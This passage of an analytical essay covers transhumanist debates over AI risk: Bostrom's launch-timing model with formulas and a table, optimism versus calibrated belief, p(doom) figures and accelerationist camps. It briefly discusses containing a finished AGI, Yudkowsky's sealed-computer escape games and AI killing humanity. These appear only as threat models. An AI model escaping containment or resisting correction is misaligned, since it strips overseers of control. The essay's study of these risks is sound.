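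More objected that preventing AI altogether would take a global authoritarian regime, which he considered an existential threat to freedom. Whether he is right depends largely on Sandberg's problem. As long as the most dangerous systems need enormous data centres, inspectors could watch a limited number of them, as they do with uranium enrichment plants. If a superintelligence could one day run on a few ordinary computers, enforcing the same treaty would mean watching almost everyone. The treaty would therefore have to end at some point or become steadily more intrusive.

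Vita-More proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people and machines each take some account of the other's preferences. She argued that a system that can express preferences may deserve moral consideration even if nobody knows whether it is conscious. According to Stellar Moments, she also compared the relationship to bargaining, where someone who never leaves the other side anything soon runs out of trading partners. But trade protects people only while they have something the machine wants and can't take. On her project's page, *Human+ AI*, she argues that the images of the black box and the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight in real systems. She is right that such images can't establish a probability.

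The page also announces a later discussion with More, Goertzel, Voss and others about methods that might make alignment more cooperative. In one of these methods, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns by working with them. While it is uncertain, it has a reason to accept correction, because the person may have information about the goal that it lacks. The method gives less protection if the machine becomes confident in the wrong goal.

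Yudkowsky and Sandberg came closest to agreement on uploading. Sandberg has long favoured emulating a whole human brain in software. He expects this to be slow and expensive, but to preserve most of what makes people safe to live with. Yudkowsky had "some hope" for making humans more intelligent, because many of them start out friendly and others can check whether they have stayed that way. He imagined a hundred extremely paranoid uploads who would cautiously modify one of their number, observe the result, and work their way up until they could solve alignment. This is close to the position of More and Vita-More, who both want people to merge with AI, though Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building separate superintelligences first.

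Nobody changed sides during the conversation. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about facts and predictions, not values, and none of them wanted AI to replace humanity. His description is mostly fair, although More's fear of a world authority and Vita-More's concern for the machines' preferences aren't predictions. Even if More and Yudkowsky agreed on the size of the extinction risk, More would still have to decide how much freedom to give up to lower it.

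## What delay costs people now alive

In the January 2026 debate, Max More pointed out that everyone alive is already dying of ageing, and that AGI might stop it. Yudkowsky can't easily dismiss this, since he used to count the daily deaths himself as a reason to hurry, and he still wants to abolish death. The argument only works for people who think ageing can be cured, but both camps inherited that hope from the Extropians. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to find a cure has to accept that more people will die of ageing with each year of delay.

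Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turned this complaint into a calculation. He puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, and replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. Other writers had compared building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill him at once or give him many healthy years. If he waits for a better surgeon, he may die before the operation takes place.

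The calculation is person-affecting, meaning that it counts only the interests of people who exist now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" matters such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. The surgery comparison depends on this restriction, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, whereas nobody would survive the disaster Bostrom has in mind.

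### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

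If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, an average of 42 years. Bostrom also multiplies the years by their quality. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit on acceptable risk rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people live another 60, the limit falls to 33.3%. These figures follow from his assumptions.

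The calculations in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show only when life expectancy would rise, as he told a reader who took them to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Average life expectancy also doesn't show who benefits. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off favors launching sooner. That holds only if the life-extending treatments reach them. In a discussion of the paper on the website LessWrong, one reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the extra centuries of life, in which case average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

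### Waiting for a safer launch

The choice becomes more realistic if researchers can make the launch safer by waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the launch happens after *t* years, people can expect to live

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

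more years. The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. Finding the *t* that makes the total largest gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, so that *r* is 0.105. The rule is then to launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years, as in Bostrom's table. Life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910, although a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

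Waiting is worthwhile at first because a year's delay cuts the risk from 50% to 45%, raising the chance of success by five percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but they had only an even chance of benefiting, so the loss is about 1.25 points. Once the risk is down to about 20%, the gain and loss from another year are equal, at two points each. Launching early makes sense if progress is very slow, because waiting gains so little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

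The table gives more of the paper's results. Each column after "Years of life only" adds a further assumption.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | Future discounted at 3% a year | Life after launch also twice as good | Extra years also worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch at once | 1.1 years |
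| 50% | 1% | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years | 44.2 years | 46.3 years |

Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years where it should list 31.4. A reader who reprogrammed the model noticed the mistake, and the formula also gives 31.4.

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. It lengthens the wait in the fourth column because the benefits of a launch are mostly centuries away, while the danger is immediate. A better life after the launch shortens the wait again. The last column accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The answers still vary enormously with the risk and the rate of safety progress, both of which are unknown.

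Bostrom overstates the harm of delay by giving everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. About 170,000 people die each day, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. Using the current rate in the formula lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years. That rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the right answer lies between 9.4 and 20 years.

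If ageing is cured, how long people live after the launch makes little difference to the acceptable risk. In the 9.4-year example, it would rise from 18.6% to 19.2% if people lived forever. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would fall to 6.4%, and the wait would again be about 20 years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and any pause between building it and putting it into general use. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. During the pause, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause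 lasts 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fast periods.

At those rates, the 1.3 years cut the risk by almost half, while the five years before them cut it by less than a quarter. If people could choose when AGI arrived, then under the model they would do best to skip the five years and start the pause now. This is why Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and taking care over the final stage.

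The advice assumes the early burst of progress, which Bostrom gives reasons for but can't measure. It also assumes that people can keep a finished AGI out of general use while they study it. Yudkowsky's games with the sealed computer were meant to cast doubt on this second assumption.

In another version, developers don't know how risky their system is, so they test it repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it fails. Under the best policy in the five-year scenario, testing delays the average launch by about two years and cuts the average risk that launching kills everybody from 20.2% to 17.3%.

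### People not yet born

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom concluded that one percentage point of safety was worth a delay of more than ten million years. The 2026 model shows how much of that conclusion came from counting future people. With the same 50% risk, falling by 10% a year, the best wait on the person-affecting view is 9.4 years. It grows to about 170 years if success brings a billion years of flourishing, as in the 2003 paper, and the only loss from delay is the time spent waiting. Adding a 0.1% chance each year that something else destroys humanity first shortens the wait to 38 years, which is still four times the person-affecting answer.

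Bostrom's new paper differs from his 2003 paper in whose interests it counts. He had already written in the earlier paper that a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should emphasise speed, and the new one develops that remark. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. He had also planned to analyse the timing with future generations included, but dropped that to keep the paper from growing even longer.

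Several readers thought Bostrom should have made the limits clearer, because the paper states the surgery comparison without conditions. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already act more as if they serve their present citizens than all possible future people. That is probably true, but a government can care much more about its present citizens and still regard extinction as a catastrophe for reasons beyond the deaths it would cause.

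A small concern for later generations changes the results a good deal. The reader who found the mistake in the table asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a delay of 11 years, by which time the risk has dropped to about 6%.

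The same reader found an uncomfortable implication in a footnote where Bostrom says the risk can also represent the share of people who die. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the second option, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, and that such a lottery would have very unequal results. Both are good reasons to think the second option is worse, but the model includes neither.

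### Parents and children

Another reply, which others in the thread credit to the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, was that ordinary people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom had written in the paper that grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but that young people might want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents. He guessed that the two would roughly cancel out.

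The interests of the young and the old may not cancel out, because the young lose little by waiting. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everybody. If only length of life matters, she gains nothing from a launch this year over a safer one next year. A parent deciding only for her benefit would wait decades, until the daughter's risk of death had risen. Delay mostly harms people who are old or ill now, and whether to risk a young person's life to save them is a question of fairness that average life expectancy can't settle. Concern for living relatives also doesn't cover the wish to have children or grandchildren who don't exist yet.

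### Living longer without AGI

Delay does less harm if people stop dying of old age anyway. David Wood, who argued with More in 2023, points to ordinary biotechnology as another route to longer lives. Bostrom agrees that this would matter. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. They could then expect a 50-year wait before launch to involve roughly as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years does now, because the last 45 years would add only as many deaths as 4.5 years at today's rate.

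Bostrom also reran his scenarios with the death rate falling to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists. In the five-year scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and a reader complained that the main tables in effect treat the chance as zero. Bostrom replied that research on ageing has been slow and that AI short of AGI might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to start any pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to use today's systems for biology research while the most dangerous projects are paused.

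Cryonics, which Bostrom's paper leaves out, would also reduce what people lose by waiting. If a successful superintelligence could revive half the people who die before the launch, the 9.4-year wait would grow to about 17 years. Bostrom told readers there was a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone signs up. Max More signed up 40 years ago, so in his own view he has less to lose from a pause than almost anyone.

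### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that his calculations don't support any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, or drive the work into secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Enforcing the pause might require a powerful system of control, and a short pause might become permanent.

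One reader objected that many of these are failed pauses, and that a pause that might fail can still be better than acceleration. That is fair, but a failed pause could be worse than no pause if it lets careless developers take the lead. The reader also expected any real global pause to last until the world agreed to lift it, and Bostrom fears that such agreement might never come.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says that today's leads are a few months long, while his scenarios often call for a pause of more than a year. Extending the pause beyond the company's lead would require an agreement between competitors or governments. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors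 checking that their biggest data centres are idle. Negotiators would probably need to start well before anyone had built AGI, and developing AGI quickly would leave them less time.

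## Optimism as a chosen attitude and belief as a calibrated estimate

Bostrom's best launch date depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe, which can only be estimated. The two camps give very different estimates, and each suspects the other of basing its estimate on temperament. The Extropians had already argued about temperament in the 1990s, because they had made optimism one of their principles.

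### More's dynamic optimist

Max More first published his essay "Dynamic Optimism" in 1990, in either the sixth or the eighth issue of *Extropy* (his messages give different numbers). In *PHIL/PSYCH*, More (1997) told the Extropians' list that he had completely rewritten it the year before. The new version begins at Oxford in the mid-1980s, where More decided that the student protesters around him cared more about being against something than about any particular cause. He wanted an alternative that wasn't complacent, and defined dynamic optimism as an attitude that "creates conditions for success by focusing and acting on possibilities and opportunities".

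The essay lists twelve characteristics of dynamic optimists. Five concern how they interpret experience. They give most of their attention to what is enjoyable or useful, don't complain pointlessly, question supposed limits, see the world as full of opportunities, and can laugh at themselves. The other seven concern how they act. Dynamic optimists are rational, keep improving themselves, experiment, trust their own competence, think they deserve to succeed, take responsibility for results, and choose encouraging company. More claimed that these habits reinforce one another, because optimism produces enthusiasm, enthusiasm produces effort, and the resulting progress justifies the optimism.

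For evidence, More relied mostly on the psychologist Martin Seligman, who tested salespeople at the insurer Met Life. The optimists sold 8% more than the pessimists in their first year and 31% more in their second. The company also hired 129 people who had failed its usual test but scored high for optimism, and in their second year they outsold the pessimists among the regular hires by 57%. Selling insurance suits More's theory well because most calls fail, a failed call does little harm, and people who keep calling sell more. He also cited a study of 69 women with breast cancer, in which those who fought the disease did better than the fatalists. This evidence is weaker because women who were less ill may have found it easier to fight.

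More said that optimism was a commitment to certain ways of thinking and behaving, not a detached estimate of probabilities. Under the heading "Rational" he told readers to proportion their beliefs to the evidence and to withhold belief from unsupported ideas, even attractive ones. But some of his other advice would bias anyone's estimates. He recommended treating a success as a sign of further success and a failure as an isolated event. Progress at the gym, for example, would suggest that one can also sort out one's finances. Someone who succeeds at five attempts out of ten but dismisses four of the failures as special cases will put her success rate at five in six, or 83%, instead of 50%.

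More knew that optimism could go wrong. He rejected the New Age belief that people entirely create their own reality, and considered it foolish optimism to expect success without acting. He admitted that no sharp line separates dynamic optimism from passive optimism. He advised readers to seek out critics, but preferably ones who shared their goals, and thought that testing ideas on people fundamentally opposed to those goals was "neither encouraging nor enlightening".

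In September 1998 More looked for a word to replace "dynamic", which reminded some members of Charles Atlas's bodybuilding course. He considered "active" but wanted a word that also implied rationality. "Practical" suggested an optimism that was both active and critical, and it didn't sound New Age. In the 1998 Principles, More contrasted practical optimism with faith, which he defined as confidence that an external force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", will solve our problems.

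### A playground or a minefield

In January 1999, Yudkowsky, then 19, wrote to the list, "Screw dynamic optimism. The future isn't a playground, it's a minefield." He added that blind panic would kill people there even faster than blind enthusiasm. In *Dynamic optimism*, More (1999) told him to read the principle before rejecting it, since it contained no claim that the future was free of dangers.

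Yudkowsky replied the same day, objecting to a sentence that said Extropians acknowledge problems but don't let them dominate their thinking. He thought problems *should* dominate it, beginning with survival, and that people had evolved to be more intelligent in negative moods than in positive ones. "Someone has to keep track of the threats," he wrote. Curt Adams, another subscriber, pointed out that the principle ruled out defeatism, not fear or worry. Anders Sandberg thought that good and bad moods helped with different kinds of problem, and that a sane person could keep both risks and possibilities in mind. Bostrom wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism."

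At the time, Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and the threats he had in mind were weapons. His gloomy temperament came before his fear of AI, so temperament alone can't explain why he changed his mind.

### When hope changes the odds

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts. About one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should happen, so if it rains on 30 of 100 such days, her estimates are too low. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill, because someone who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated without helping anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

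In essays on rationality from 2006 and 2007, Yudkowsky argued that belief should follow the evidence, whether or not the belief is useful. He also thought that choosing a useful belief was harder than it sounds, because people can't know whether a comforting belief will help until they find out how bad their situation is, and by then they can no longer sincerely hold it.

More's best reply is that sometimes the evidence depends on the belief. Suppose that a founder's chance of success depends on her confidence in this way:

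chance of success = 0.1 + 0.4 × confidence

With no confidence, the founder has a 10% chance of success. If she is 90% confident, her chance rises to 46%, more than four times as high, but she still overestimates it by 44 percentage points. Her confidence matches her real chance only at about 17%. If confidence helps only by making her work harder, a founder who can work just as hard while estimating her chances at 46% gets the full benefit and is also calibrated.

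Some beliefs are entirely self-fulfilling. A sound bank will survive if its depositors expect it to, but it can fail if they expect it to fail and withdraw their money. By contrast, nobody's confidence changes an asteroid's path, though hope could still affect whether engineers finish a spacecraft to deflect it.

AI risk resembles the founder's problem for some people and the asteroid for others. Researchers looking for ways to make superintelligence safe are in much the same position as the insurance salespeople. Most of their ideas will fail, a failed attempt usually does little harm, and those who think the problem is hopeless may give up too soon. An executive deciding whether to launch a finished system is closer to the asteroid case, because the system's goals are already either acceptable or not, and optimism mainly affects how carefully the company checks them. Max More quotes advice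 from Thomas Watson, who built up IBM, to double your failure rate, but this only works for people who survive their failures.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether its readers should still pay into a pension. They should, because even if that figure is right, there is a 90% chance that they will live past 2030 and may need the money. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, points out in an interview with the newspaper that the people making the decisions about AI are not the ones carrying most of the risk. She compares them to bankers before the 2008 crash. More's essay is mainly about people taking calculated risks with their own careers and health. It gives no reason to put much weight on an executive's self-confidence when the risk falls on everybody.

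### Optimism as a virus

Guillaume Verdon wanted to spread optimism through a whole population. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that around the start of 2022, social media algorithms were amplifying pessimism about technology. He thought this "doom mindset" was destructive because it was "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a bad future makes it more likely. He set out to engineer "viral optimism" because he believed that people who expect a better future and think they can bring it about make it more likely.

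The word "hyperstition" comes from Nick Land's circle. Avanessian and Hennig explain it as a blend of "hype" and "superstition", and quote Land's description of it as an experimental science "of self-fulfilling prophecies". Verdon may have picked it up second-hand, but it is another distinctive term that e/acc shares with Land and not with More.

The expectation that AGI will arrive soon can be partly self-fulfilling. If enough people hold it, they will fund data centres, and the money may bring AGI sooner. But expecting AGI to be safe does not make it safe in the same way. The one direct effect expectations might have on safety is through training data. Engineers train language models on human writing, including forecasts of doom, and these forecasts could conceivably influence how the models behave. Even then, the remedy would be to change the training data, which a company can do whatever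 its employees believe.

Verdon also told Fridman that "the laws of physics say" the future will be better, at least statistically. This is partly faith by More's 1998 definition, since it relies on an external force. Verdon adds that people have to make it happen, which brings him closer to practical optimism.

The two men differ more in tone. More advised optimists to be for things and not against them. Turing Church quotes Verdon calling for "fuck you optimism", and Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes Verdon's reaction to a residency for people making videos about AI's dangers. He accused the doomers of running propaganda factories and called this "evil". But More's essay opens with an unflattering portrait of student protesters, so he didn't always follow his advice either.

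### Doom as a mood

Several critics think doom is itself a mood. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, calls it an "apocalyptic sensibility" because he finds that people who share the feeling have very different expectations. Véliz suspects some forecasts are marketing, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes AI doom as a story imposed by the AI industry. Verdon says evolution made people imagine frightening futures too readily, and that neurotic people do it all day.

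Verdon and the young Yudkowsky started from the same fact about evolution and drew opposite conclusions. An animal that flees from ten harmless noises for every real predator is badly calibrated, but it may still be behaving sensibly, because running away is much less harmful than being eaten. If ignoring a real predator is 100 times as bad as running away, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. People can likewise take precautions against a 5% risk of extinction without persuading themselves that it is 95%.

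Schliesser himself says that this mood is to be expected once science can produce weapons of mass destruction at limited cost, and that nuclear weapons gave rise to a similar sensibility. Forecasters don't always sound gloomy, though. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that one AI researcher reports the possible end of humanity like a fun little fact and that another buries it under dry qualifications. Frightened and cheerful forecasters alike can be right or wrong about a danger, so their mood doesn't settle its probability.

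A belief in doom could be self-fulfilling if it led safety researchers to despair or persuaded companies that they had to build dangerous AI before somebody worse did, which was part of the reasoning of OpenAI's founders. A warning can also prevent what it predicts, as when people who fear a flood build a wall, but Verdon considers only the self-fulfilling case.

### What a probability of doom measures

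People call these estimates "p(doom)", as though they all referred to the same event. The figures that Wennerberg and The Irish Times quote show how much the events differ:

| Who | Probability | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine expert forecasters | 30.5% | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 |
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | 2.1% | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 |
| The same group | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 |
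| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic (2026) | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Within a decade |
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher (2026) | "Maybe 20%" | Misaligned AI prevents normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a war | Within a year |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. The group estimates are about three years old, and the 2026 ones come from two individuals who work on AI safety, so the table can't show what experts as a whole now think. The Irish Times also attributes a figure of more than 10% by 2030 to a whistleblower at Anthropic. This may be a separate forecast, or it may be Hubinger's, misreported as covering four years instead of ten. A 10% probability works out to about 1% a year over a decade, but more than 2.5% a year over four years.

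The nine forecasters' figure of 30.5% is 80 times the larger group's figure of 0.38% for extinction. Even if the two figures covered the same event and date, there would be no obviously correct way to combine them. Their simple average is 15%, but averaging the odds geometrically, another common method, gives about 4%. Véliz concludes that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless", although she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Cluelessness is an equally good reason to distrust both figures.

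Some of the disagreement is about whether anyone will build superintelligence, rather than how dangerous it would be. Suppose two people both think superintelligence, if built, would have an 80% chance of killing everyone. One thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will build it, and the other expects a treaty and says 25%. Their probabilities of doom are 72% and 20%, so the second person sounds much less worried.

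Verdon refuses to give a probability, saying that the world is too chaotic and that anyone who could predict it that well would be rich from the stock market. Chaos does rule out detailed forecasts, but it can still allow rough probabilities. People know roughly how often it rains, even though nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year. Verdon also asks doomers to give a probability for each step on the way to disaster, much as More relied on a list of obstacles. Yet he compares probabilities himself in the same conversation, when he says that a small group using AI to control everyone is much more likely than the doomers' scenarios.

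Forecasts of human extinction are hard to score. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives the next decade, a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction gets a penalty of 0.01, and one who gave 0.4% gets almost none. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to calculate the scores. Survival would also be weak evidence about who was right, since someone who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should move only to about 52.5% in favour of the lower figure. And because humanity can go extinct only once, there won't be the many similar events needed to measure calibration.

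Shlegeris's forecast is easier to test, because it covers a single year and includes disasters that most people would survive. If he gave the same 20% every year for ten years and nothing happened, his estimates would imply that such a run had only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰), and readers could reasonably start to doubt him. Wennerberg also reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can match the employees of an AI laboratory in 2027, which readers will soon be able to check. A good record on such questions would be a reason to trust the group more about AI progress, but much weaker evidence that it can judge what a superintelligence would do.

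### Nielsen's wise optimist

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued in Hanson's 1998 discussion that very intelligent machines need not want power, has since become much more worried. He worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and then began to doubt whether he should have. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024), he says he considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book on neural networks offline, but decided these gestures were reflexive and he needed to understand the problem first.

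His main fear is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with ordinary resources could follow to do catastrophic damage, for example by making a pandemic. He thinks people will probably discover such recipes if research continues under existing institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. His 1998 reassurance doesn't address this danger, because a machine with no wish for power could still obediently give a recipe to a doomsday cult.

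Nielsen thinks the disagreement over existential risk comes partly from training. Physicists and chemists have an intuition for how much power is hidden in matter, economists have one for scarcity, and each group finds it hard to share the other's. He accepts that people are right to demand a detailed argument, like the one Szilard and Einstein gave President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, but he sees three obstacles to providing one. If a person can describe a route to extinction, discovering it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A convincing enough warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. And careful people hesitate to publish instructions for killing everyone. These are good reasons not to treat the lack of a detailed scenario as proof of safety, but they aren't evidence of danger, since someone whose fear was mistaken could give the same three reasons.

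Nielsen's optimism consists mostly of asking what ideas and institutions would let people have the benefits of science with enough safety. He says ruin is likely *if* present institutions continue, which leaves people something to do about it. Max More would recognise this as practical optimism, though Nielsen lets the problem dominate his thinking, as Yudkowsky said it should. For encouragement, Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them.

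## Who may claim the transhumanist inheritance

Nate Soares, who wants a treaty against superintelligence, calls himself a techno-optimist. So does the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI causes deaths. Both can plausibly claim to have inherited the Extropians' hopes, because transhumanists agree that longer lives and greater intelligence would be good but have never agreed on how much risk people should take to get them.

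### Yudkowsky's simplified humanism

The safety camp's best text is a short 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky describes transhumanism as ordinary humanism without the exceptions. He argues that anyone who can should save a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line and cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating illness. If life and health are good at those ages, he sees no reason why they should be bad at 95 or 150. Likewise, he reasons that if it is good to stop a boy's IQ from falling from 120 to 110, it is also good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120. He sets no upper limit on life or intelligence, and leaves science to find out what is physically possible.

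A bioethicist could reply that extra years might be worth less and less without ever becoming bad. The essay also gives no advice about risk. Yudkowsky writes that whoever can save lives should "go ahead", no matter how new or strange the remedy is, and an accelerationist could quote this against his wish to ban superintelligence, which might cure ageing. But he would raise the sister's IQ only if the technology worked "without negative side effects", and if he is right about superintelligence, it would kill everybody. He objected to exceptions in what people value, and a ban on one technology isn't such an exception.

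History supports his account of transhumanism. Bostrom also traces its roots to rational humanism, and quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, who wondered in the eighteenth century whether people would one day die only in extraordinary accidents. But the essay doesn't mention markets or AI, so accelerationists can accept all of it too.

Soares shares some of the Extropians' reading. Raskin records in *Interview with Nate Soares* that Soares counts Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* among his favourite books and finds today's popular media too cynical. In the novel, researchers in a galaxy full of marvellous technology accidentally awaken a hostile superintelligence, so the book fits both his optimism about technology and the exception he makes for superintelligence.

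### Andreessen's saints and enemies

Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 5,200 words and 113 uses of "We believe". He calls AI a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics, and says capitalism and technology together "may be the most pro-human thing there is". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation that his firm reposted in January 2026, discusses how technology could improve people's quality of life. Andreessen therefore wants machines to serve people, as most Extropians did.

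Andreessen ends the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with a list of "patron saints", 56 of them according to the manifesto's page on Kris Yotam's wiki. They include Nick Land, the e/acc founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord, and Ray Kurzweil, but not Max More. Kurzweil connects the list to the Extropians, but he is an odd choice because he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Andreessen put "existential risk" on his list of hostile ideas. That list also includes the precautionary principle, which More opposes too.

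### Two Extropians judge e/acc

In 2023, Giulio Prisco considered adopting the e/acc label and found no reason not to. He liked its radical libertarianism, although he called himself more moderate in practice and joked that his taste for calm contemplation might make him "slow/acc". In Turing Church, he also compared e/acc to the Italian futurists, who loved trains as symbols of accelerating progress. Andreessen lists their founder, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, among his patron saints. The enthusiasm for progress that Prisco recognised in e/acc is therefore older than the Extropians, and e/acc did not necessarily get it from them. One reader, who shared most of e/acc's goals but preferred virtue ethics, suggested a reason to refuse the label: e/acc seemed to be for utilitarians.

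More was less approving in an essay about e/acc published on 29 October 2024, which he summarised for his newsletter in a passage that Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He finds that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several singularitarian writers, and mentions that the economist Noah Smith noticed its "extropian enthusiasm". Shared enthusiasm is only a resemblance, and Land was the only accelerationist the founders acknowledged. More also says the founders got transhumanism wrong when they contrasted themselves with it, and he criticises the instruction to follow the will of the universe. Still, he concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong".

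He then outlines "long/acc", or longevity accelerationism, which starts from the importance of life extension. It restores the hope of personal survival, which the founders of e/acc had left out. It also changes what should be accelerated, because someone who mainly wants to live longer has good reason to speed up research on ageing, but with AI also has to weigh the risk, like the patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison.

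More has worked hard to defend his own version of transhumanism, including in a series called "True Transhumanism". In "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", a September 2025 post in his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts*, he corrects the journalist Matt Taibbi and Aaron Kheriaty. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes transhumanism as "distinctly schismatic" and More's attempt to guard one version of it as futile, since others, such as Bostrom, have become more influential. Bostrom's influence doesn't make his version correct, but More has no authority to stop either camp from using the name.

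He couldn't exclude the safety camp without contradicting his own definitions. In Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he calls transhumanism a life philosophy, a movement and an area of study, and he says the study covers the "potential dangers" of the technologies. Someone who wants to overcome ageing and spends a career on the dangers of AI easily qualifies as a transhumanist.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

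Vitalik Buterin tried to combine speed with caution. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposed d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". He asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them, and he wants faster progress on those that protect, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to hack.

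Buterin treats superintelligence differently from other inventions because it could kill everyone or leave people powerless. Like More, he would rather people merge with machines. In January 2025 he proposed making AI developers and users legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

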